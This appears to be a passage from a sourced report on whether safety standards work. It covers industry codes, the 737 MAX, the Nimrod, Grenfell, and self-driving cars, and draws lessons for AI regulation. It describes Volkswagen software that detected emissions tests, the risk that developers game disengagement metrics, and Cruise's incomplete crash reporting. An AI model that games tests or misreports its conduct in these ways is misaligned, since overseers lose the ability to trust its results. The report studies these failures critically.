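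King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how vague the codes were. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association, whose approach a board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

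In a 2000 study, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms. Members cut their pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The whole industry was getting cleaner, so anyone who looked only at members' progress would have thought the programme was working.

A gap between members and non-members could reflect which firms joined, since those with poor records may have had more reason to seek the better reputation the programme offered. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted whether a plant's owner would join from features of the owner's other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They found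 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. That result depends on the assumption about the other plants, which could fail if one head office sets environmental policy for all of them.

The same two economists reached a more favourable result on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that members had substantially fewer accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. One possible explanation is that firms have more reason of their own to follow good advice about explosions, which wreck their own plants, than about pollution, which mostly harms other people.

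The association made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005, partly in response to criticism, but the effect is hard to determine. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's view that successful schemes often use outside checkers and also need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This is a general judgement about many schemes and doesn't measure the effect of this one. The association had also replaced the old codes with a new management system by 2002, so any later improvement can't be attributed to the auditors alone.

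Voluntary programmes can also appear more effective than they are if they admit only firms with few injuries. OSHA reports that members of its voluntary programme have far fewer injuries than their industries' average, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining. Levine imagines 100 firms that adopt a useless safety method. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms may join. The members then appear both safer than average and much improved.

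### Late medicines and expensive reactors

Safety rules can also do harm by delaying or preventing useful products. In 1962, Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs reaching the American market then fell by more than half. In a 1973 study, Peltzman found little evidence that the law had mainly kept out ineffective drugs, and concluded that patients lost more from it than they gained.

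Defenders of the law reply that drug discovery was slowing anyway. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. The fall there was smaller, which suggests that the American law caused part of the decline in the United States. The argument is hard to settle because the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, while the people who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner cannot. A regulator who fears blame will tend to worry more about the victims of harmful drugs.

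The dispute over nuclear power is about money. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of American regulatory guides for reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. In the version of the essay published by AEI, a Washington think tank, Pielke cites a 2016 analysis by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which found that reactors under construction during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier reactors and took 2.2 times as long to build.

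New rules can't explain all of that gap. A reactor already running late was more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so the later group contained more troubled projects to begin with. *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) also objects to the analysis's use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction and therefore much of the cost of delay.

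Pielke also cites a finding that 72% of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Both regulation and bad management create that kind of work. The Cato Institute is generally sceptical of regulation, but its *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* acknowledges that the two causes are hard to separate. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* is less cautious about blaming regulation.

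None of these figures includes the accidents that the added rules may have prevented, so they can't show whether the rules were worth their cost. They do support the narrower point that a requirement imposed halfway through construction can cost far more than the same requirement imposed at the design stage.

### Standards, legal force and inspection

A written standard seems to do little by itself when following it mainly benefits outsiders. The pollution studies of Responsible Care are the best evidence for this, and the accident study suggests that a code helps more when companies also gain from it. The wording also matters, because a company can meet a demand for "ongoing reduction" with almost any effort, but a carmaker can meet a seat belt requirement only by installing seat belts.

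The case for binding standards rests mostly on evidence from cars. NHTSA attributes about a third of the lives saved to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, so legal requirements were not the only thing that worked. But they also covered manufacturers who would not have fitted the equipment and buyers who would otherwise have gone without it. No study here compares binding and voluntary versions of the same standard at the same time, which would be the cleanest test. A binding rule must also be specific enough to enforce, and the 1838 steamboat law was not, because it required inspections without specifying a test.

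The best-designed studies are of inspection, and they found a fairly modest effect, with roughly 3% to 9% fewer injuries in the lottery studies. Car standards appear to have saved many lives despite self-certification, perhaps because a regulator can test the finished car. Inspection probably matters more for a process standard, such as one requiring hazard analysis, because an outsider can't tell from the product whether its maker did the analysis honestly.

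### How far this applies to AI

These findings come from industries with common, countable injuries and known remedies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.4% fall in accidents, a study needs about 1,600 accidents in each of two equal groups, even if the accidents are independent. Nobody could run the California study on frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them and regulators can't wait for catastrophic accidents to accumulate.

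The size of the benefits doesn't carry over to AI either, because earlier rules only had to get companies to install proven devices such as seat belts and machine guards. For many dangers from advanced AI, engineers don't yet have an equivalent that a rule could require. A binding standard could still make developers test their systems and disclose the results, but the car figures don't show how many lives that would save.

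The findings about incentives should apply better to AI, because they depend less on the technology. An AI company that assesses its own progress against a loosely worded pledge is in much the same position as an early member of Responsible Care. Changing rules midway may cause more trouble for AI than it did for reactors, since AI changes faster and its rules will need revising more often. Any rule that delays a useful AI system also harms the people it would have helped, who are as hard to identify as the people harmed when a medicine is delayed.

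Everyday AI harms, such as bad medical advice or faulty code, may be frequent enough to study properly. Levine urges governments to build evaluation into their programmes from the start. An AI regulator could audit deployed products chosen at random, then compare their later complaints and errors with those of products it didn't audit.

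## Why do products that meet the standards sometimes still kill people?

Binding safety rules applied to the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft and the cladding on Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and someone with the authority to object had signed off each one as acceptably safe. Two MAX crashes, a fire aboard a Nimrod and the Grenfell fire still killed 432 people between 2006 and 2019.

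### How a minor function on the 737 MAX became dangerous

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It put larger engines on a design first certified in 1967 and wanted airlines' existing 737 pilots to fly the new plane without simulator training. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

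According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, MCAS activated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

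Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

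The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker, so its engineers knew how to make one.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as first delivered | 737 MAX after the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors used | At least two | One | Two; MCAS shuts off if they disagree |
| Activations | Once | Again and again while the reading stays high | Once each time the angle rises |
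| Power over the stabiliser | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Never more than the pilot can counter by pulling back |

On 29 October 2018, the sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157.

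### Grading the hazard

Aviation rules allow a "major" failure roughly once in 100,000 flight hours. They allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two levels below catastrophic, so the rules allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

Suppose 400 aircraft each fly nine hours a day, or about 1.3 million hours a year together. At the permitted rates, a major failure would happen about 13 times a year and a catastrophic one about once every 760 years. Classifying a failure as major rather than catastrophic is therefore safe only if pilots can cope with it practically every time.

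Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. A broken sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that crews on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, faced these distractions and did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On that earlier flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to stop the movement.

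Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance to manufacturers, that pilots would relieve heavy control forces immediately. Following the guidance therefore helped produce the wrong grade. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

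Accounts differ on how well Boeing rechecked the hazard after making MCAS stronger. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had tried the new version in a simulator and that the hazard's grade had not changed. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing completed a key safety assessment before the redesign and did not repeat it before certification. Both accounts could be true, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that Boeing updated its hazard analyses inconsistently as the design changed.

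### Who approved MCAS

Under delegated certification, some Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it handed that to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

Boeing played down MCAS for years. In June 2013 its staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older function, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved the plan. On 30 March 2016, managers approved the stronger MCAS at 8:00. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the redesign,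 and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot had heard about it.

In 2015 one of Boeing's delegated staff asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but the concern did not reach the FAA. When Boeing surveyed its delegated staff in 2016, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure.

The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The international review was less critical of delegation, noting that most aviation authorities delegate work and concluding that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. In its view, the FAA had too few specialists on the project and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

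These explanations call for different remedies. A captured regulator needs protection from the company's influence, while an ignorant one needs more engineers and better information. For MCAS, the evidence of ignorance is stronger, since the official who approved the manual change did not know what MCAS could do. The evidence of capture comes mostly from other decisions, such as when FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

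After the Lion Air crash, an FAA draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations. The international review concluded more generally that regulations can't cover every way complex systems interact, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. The MAX was arguably not fully compliant, though. Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft without a working warning that the two sensors disagreed, although the approved design included one. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

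### Taking delegation back, and returning it

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA also approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who pressure those employees can face penalties. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

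The evidence on how well this worked is mixed. An expert panel required by the law reported in 2024 that retaliation against delegated staff at Boeing had become harder but was still possible. The FAA seems to have done more of the work itself on the next model, the MAX-7. According to FAA (2026), the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors before certifying the plane in August, after almost a decade. The largest model, the MAX 10, won approval in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

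It will take years to learn from accident records whether the extra scrutiny made these models safer. To show with 95% confidence that a model crashes fatally less than once in 3 million flights, airlines would need to fly it about 9 million times without a fatal crash. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would take about 16 years to do that.

Press reports that Boeing can again certify its own jets refer to airworthiness certificates, which confirm that individual finished aircraft are safe to operate. Design certification is a separate approval, which the FAA gives once for every aircraft built to that design. The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it announced that Boeing would resume issuing them on alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025), and in July 2026 it returned the whole job to Boeing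 for both types (FAA, 2026).

*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA based that decision on months in which Boeing and government inspectors reached similar findings. This suggests that Boeing was candid in its final checks, but both groups could have missed the same defects. The checks also couldn't reveal a flaw like MCAS, because MCAS was part of the approved design of the aircraft that crashed. The FAA says its inspectors can now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. Boeing's failure at that stage led to the January 2024 accident in which a panel with missing bolts blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

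The FAA's oversight of aircraft makers and their suppliers is still under outside review. The Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of it in November 2026, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a duct that carried very hot air from the engines through a bay beside a fuel tank. The danger had existed for decades, and the RAF had made it worse by adding equipment for mid-air refuelling.

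The Nimrod had a safety case, which the Ministry of Defence required and the manufacturer BAE Systems largely wrote. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the government's independent review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The risk of fire from the hot duct was among them. Haddon-Cave found that in 2004 BAE nevertheless gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.

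Two further checks failed. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, did not read BAE's reports properly before supporting the work. The ministry's project team, which approved the work, then dealt with the outstanding hazards on inadequate grounds. None of BAE, QinetiQ or the project team seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft could catch fire.

Haddon-Cave thought the main reason was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for over 30 years. The people writing its safety case were documenting a conclusion they already held. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, sees this as a general weakness of safety cases. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, so she recommends that analysts try to show that it is unsafe.

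Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, rename them "risk cases", and have the people who run the aircraft write and use them. He also recommended a stronger, independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It is hard to judge from accident counts whether the authority has worked, because the RAF retired this type of Nimrod the same year and its other fleets are small.

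The evidence from North Sea oil is somewhat better. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case that an outside regulator had to accept. Serious leaks of oil and gas became less common over the following decades, but equipment also improved and production fell, so the safety cases can't explain the whole decline.

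### Passing the fire test

Grenfell Tower burned on 14 June 2017, killing 72 people. The fire started in a kitchen and spread up the outside of the building through cladding added in a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation.

Arconic made the panels, which had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet them on flat or fold them into hanging trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. Arconic's tests from 2004 onwards showed that the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the flat panels. The inquiry found that Arconic withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, which then issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms. Arconic denies that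 it misled anyone.

Celotex made most of the insulation. It wanted to sell its foam for buildings over 18 metres tall, which generally required passing a large fire test, BS 8414. The laboratory builds a section of wall several storeys high, lights a fire at the bottom and measures how the heat spreads. Celotex's first attempt, in early 2014, failed. For the second, it added fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall. The wall passed, but the published description omitted the boards. The inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment, the former government laboratory that ran the test, were complicit.

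Kingspan, which supplied a small amount of the insulation, passed the test in 2005 and then changed the composition of its foam. It kept using the old result to sell the new foam for tall buildings of many designs. Even for the original foam, the result applied only to walls built with the exact combination of materials tested.

The certifier and the laboratory both earned fees from the manufacturers they assessed, and the inquiry thought that commercial interests had weakened their independence. Although Grenfell itself had certificates, the inquiry concluded in 2019 that its outside walls broke the building regulations, which required them to resist the spread of fire adequately.

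In late 2018, the government banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings in England over 18 metres tall. A rule like this is harder to game than a fire test, because an inspector mainly has to check what a wall is made of. But it also bans some walls that would have been safe. Since 2023, developers of tall residential blocks have needed a new regulator's approval before construction starts. The target for a decision is 12 weeks, but in 2025 many applications took more than six months. Fatal cladding fires are too rare for anyone to measure the benefit yet.

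Car emissions offer better evidence that a regulator can fix a gamed test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected the laboratory test and turned up the pollution controls for it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. From 2017, the European Union added a test with portable equipment on ordinary roads, which is much harder for software to detect. Roadside measurements have since found far lower emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from slightly older ones, although the laboratory limit had not changed.

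### When companies help write the rules

Companies can also influence the standard itself, so they have less need to cheat. Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more, and Congress passed it in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from a modern requirement for cockpit alerts, arguing that a new alerting system would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

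The 2020 law set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without modern alerts. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 missed it, Congress exempted them but required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false alarms. This was arguably a reasonable compromise, since pilots who switch between versions of the 737 benefit from similar cockpits. It also shows how hard it is to hold a large manufacturer to a deadline when thousands of jobs and hundreds of orders are at stake.

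In Britain, official guidance accepted cladding panels based partly on a test of their surface, which revealed little about how a plastic core would burn. In 2001, a panel with a polyethylene core burned violently in a test for the government. The inquiry criticised officials for not publishing the result or tightening the guidance. In 2014, an alliance of building control bodies, some of which competed for builders' fees, advised that an expert's desktop study could replace a fire test.

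There is little evidence on whether the obvious remedy, giving outsiders more say on committees, leads to safer standards. Excluding industry would also lose much of the knowledge that a good standard needs. Engineers and manufacturers wrote most of the American boiler code, and it was still stricter than many firms' practice.

### Does this make standards useless?

A fatal accident involving a certified product reveals little about whether certification works. When nearly every product is certified, many of the ones that fail will be certified. Suppose 990,000 products meet a standard and each has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone, while 10,000 don't meet it and each has a one in 1,000 chance. Each group will cause about ten deaths, so about half the deaths will involve products that met the standard, even though meeting it made a product a hundred times safer.

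Flying became very safe under largely the same regime, including delegation, that approved the MAX. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimate that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million. The two counts may define accidents slightly differently. More people died in 2025 than in 2024, as an Air India crash killed 260 and a collision over Washington killed 67. The Washington collision was the first major fatal crash of an American airliner in almost 16 years.

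Certification standards can't explain all of this improvement. Jet engines also became more reliable, and airlines got better weather forecasts, simulators and air traffic control. But regulators made some of the most useful equipment compulsory, such as devices that warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Governments also investigate crashes and then change the rules. In the United States, the NTSB investigates independently of the FAA and publishes its findings, an arrangement that Barkett and colleagues want for AI.

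The MAX is an exception that shows how much a poor approval can matter. It had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights, at least five times the average rate of the period. Regulators around the world then grounded it. In the United States it stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected faults that FAA (2022) lists, including the single sensor and the repeated commands. Under a voluntary standard, Boeing and the airlines would have decided whether to ground it, and Boeing was still defending the aircraft's safety after the second crash.

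## What has happened with self-driving cars, whose safety standards are voluntary in the United States?

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a test of voluntary safety standards for AI. Published standards for driving software have existed since about 2020, but American federal law does not require anyone to follow them.

No federal standard covers how well the software must drive, but other federal rules bind these companies. A self-driving car must meet the same standards for brakes, lights and crash protection as any other car, unless the road safety regulator, NHTSA, grants an exemption. NHTSA can also order a recall when a car has a dangerous defect, even if the car meets every standard, and since 2021 it has required developers to report crashes. States decide which companies may run the cars on their roads.

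### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise without any fault. Engineers look for a limitation of the system and a condition that exposes it, such as a camera that sees poorly in glare and a westbound road at sunset. They can then add another kind of sensor, keep the car off that road at that hour, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

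Engineers can fix the dangerous situations they know about one by one. ISO 21448 also makes them search for situations they don't know about, which is harder, because fixing every surprise so far doesn't show how many remain. Statisticians have a rough estimate for this:

chance that the next mile brings a new kind of surprise ≈ kinds of surprise seen exactly once / miles driven

If a fleet has driven a million miles and met 40 kinds of surprise exactly once each, it will meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles, even after engineers have fixed how the cars handle all 40.

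UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. It lists many pitfalls that the developer must either address or give a reason for not addressing. The developer must also keep checking the case after release. If the case assumes that the software rarely mistakes a pedestrian for something else, the developer has to count such mistakes on the road and revise the case if there are too many. An independent assessor reviews the case, but UL 4600 sets no driving test.

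In December 2020 NHTSA published an early proposal for a federal framework that drew on industry standards. The agency asked whether to use ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as guidance or in regulation. The proposal did not lead to a binding rule.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, before either of the newer standards existed, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data.

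| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The label went back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software held off braking for one second |
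| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person consistently as a pedestrian, and it never tracked Herzberg that way.

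Uber had programmed the one-second pause to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not to make it less severe. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres away from her. If it had braked from then on at 7 metres per second squared, the most that the software allowed, it would have reached her at about

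√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

That is 18 mph, and most pedestrians hit at that speed survive. The calculation leaves out the fraction of a second that brakes need to build up force.

Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's own might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management.

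The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and she had made the same trip 73 times without a crash, so Uber could have foreseen the distraction. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

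Uber could evidently have kept most of these protections. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on, and it had put a second operator back in each car. Uber had also trained its operators to expect jaywalking. It had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's automatic braking, but doing so without an equally capable replacement was arguably a safety shortcut.

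None of this broke a federal safety standard, because federal law did not require automatic emergency braking. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with an operator in the car. The NTSB's Ensar Becic said in 2020 that investigators kept asking how to judge a developer's precautions "since there are no standards and assessment protocols", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. NHTSA invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but only 23 of the 66 companies with Californian testing permits had done so, and Becic called some of the assessments marketing brochures.

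A voluntary scheme can work better than that. Pennsylvania introduced an optional testing permit a few months after the crash, and all six developers testing there applied for it. The permit gave them a public stamp of approval, which they wanted. State officials read each application and asked for more information before approving it, whereas NHTSA published no evaluation of the self-assessments it received.

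### Cruise in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet as it did so. She survived with serious injuries.

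Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, but it was dangerous here because the software had lost track of the person under the car. NHTSA's 2017 guidance had listed behaviour after a crash among 12 subjects for developers to consider, but it gave little detail and set no requirements.

Cruise then failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor connection and had not described the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

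The fines were tiny compared with that investment. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more. The market and a state regulator can therefore punish a careless developer severely without a safety standard, but in this case they did so only after a visible injury. The federal penalties were for bad reporting, and no American regulator had required Cruise to follow ISO 21448 or UL 4600.

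### Pressure to deploy, and the case against early rules

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the writing of UL 4600, argues that companies under pressure to deploy benefit from cutting corners. Investors can see launches, new cities and driverless miles, but they can't tell whether a hazard analysis is any good. A car with poor safety engineering may also drive for months without a serious crash. A company that skips safety engineering therefore looks as good as one that does it, and reaches the market sooner. Koopman wants NHTSA to require developers to follow the standards their own industry helped write.

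Public measures of progress can add to this pressure. California required developers to report each year how often the software or the operator had ended automated driving during tests. The NTSB cites a warning by Koopman and a colleague that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. A cautious company that handed control back at the first sign of trouble would look worse.

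The Uber and Cruise cases fit Koopman's argument. Less than two months before its crash, Cruise had won permission to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. But two companies with well-known failures are a biased sample. Alphabet's Waymo worked under the same federal rules, expanded more slowly and has a much better record. Koopman also has a personal stake in UL 4600, though that doesn't make the argument about incentives wrong.

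Developers reply that fixed rules would lock in a technology that is still immature. Companies disagree about basics, such as whether a car needs laser sensors or only cameras, and a rule written around one design might ban a better one. FreightWaves quotes Gretchen Effgen of the developer Hyundai-Aptiv, who accepted oversight but opposed rules that "dictate an outcome".

Existing car standards show that this can happen, because they require equipment meant for human drivers. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The objection is weaker against UL 4600, which leaves the choice of technology to the developer. But UL published three editions between 2020 and 2023, so a law that cited the first would soon have been out of date.

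### Waymo's safety record

Waymo is the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, and its record is the best evidence that a developer can do well without a binding standard for its driving software. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police records and mileage from the same cities, excluded freeways, and added an allowance for crashes not reported to the police.

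Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 85% figure is based on very few crashes, so it is much less certain than it appears. By June 2025, Waymo had driven 96 million miles and reported 91% fewer serious crashes.

Critics point out that Waymo's own staff produced these comparisons. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars that lack modern crash-avoidance equipment. Koopman thinks a fairer comparison would be with a careful driver in a modern car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses these criticisms. It used liability claims, which mostly leave out crashes that were someone else's fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to two injury claims, while human drivers would have led to about 26. The gap was almost as large when the researchers compared Waymo only with recent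 car models, but they did not single out careful drivers.

The data on deaths are weaker, because human drivers would have caused only about one death over Waymo's first 96 million miles. But a fleet of 3,900 cars would cover 195 million miles a year if each car drove 50,000, so Waymo may soon have enough miles for a useful comparison, as long as new software doesn't change the risk in the meantime.

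In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. This was Waymo's sixth recall, according to Popa's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway driving. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal.

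The 2025 crash comparison could not have revealed the construction-zone problem, because it left out freeways and because a car that enters a work zone without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. A software flaw can affect every car in a fleet, although one update can fix them all. Roadworks are common, so an outside assessor might well have asked about them before Waymo began offering freeway rides. The recall system responded without needing a driving standard, but only after repeated incidents.

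### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Under the text on Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell a self-driving system without developing a safety case for it. The case would have to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and include:

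- the hardware and software, with their backups
- the roads and conditions the system can handle
- the hazard analyses, and the criteria the manufacturer used to decide that the results were acceptable
- how the system copes with pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys traffic law, and comes to a safe stop

NHTSA would have to turn this duty into a vehicle safety standard by 30 September 2027, but the manufacturer would have to hand over the safety case only "upon request". Critics complain that NHTSA might not read a case until somebody has been hurt. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that developers who intend to test on public roads submit a safety report, and that NHTSA evaluate it.

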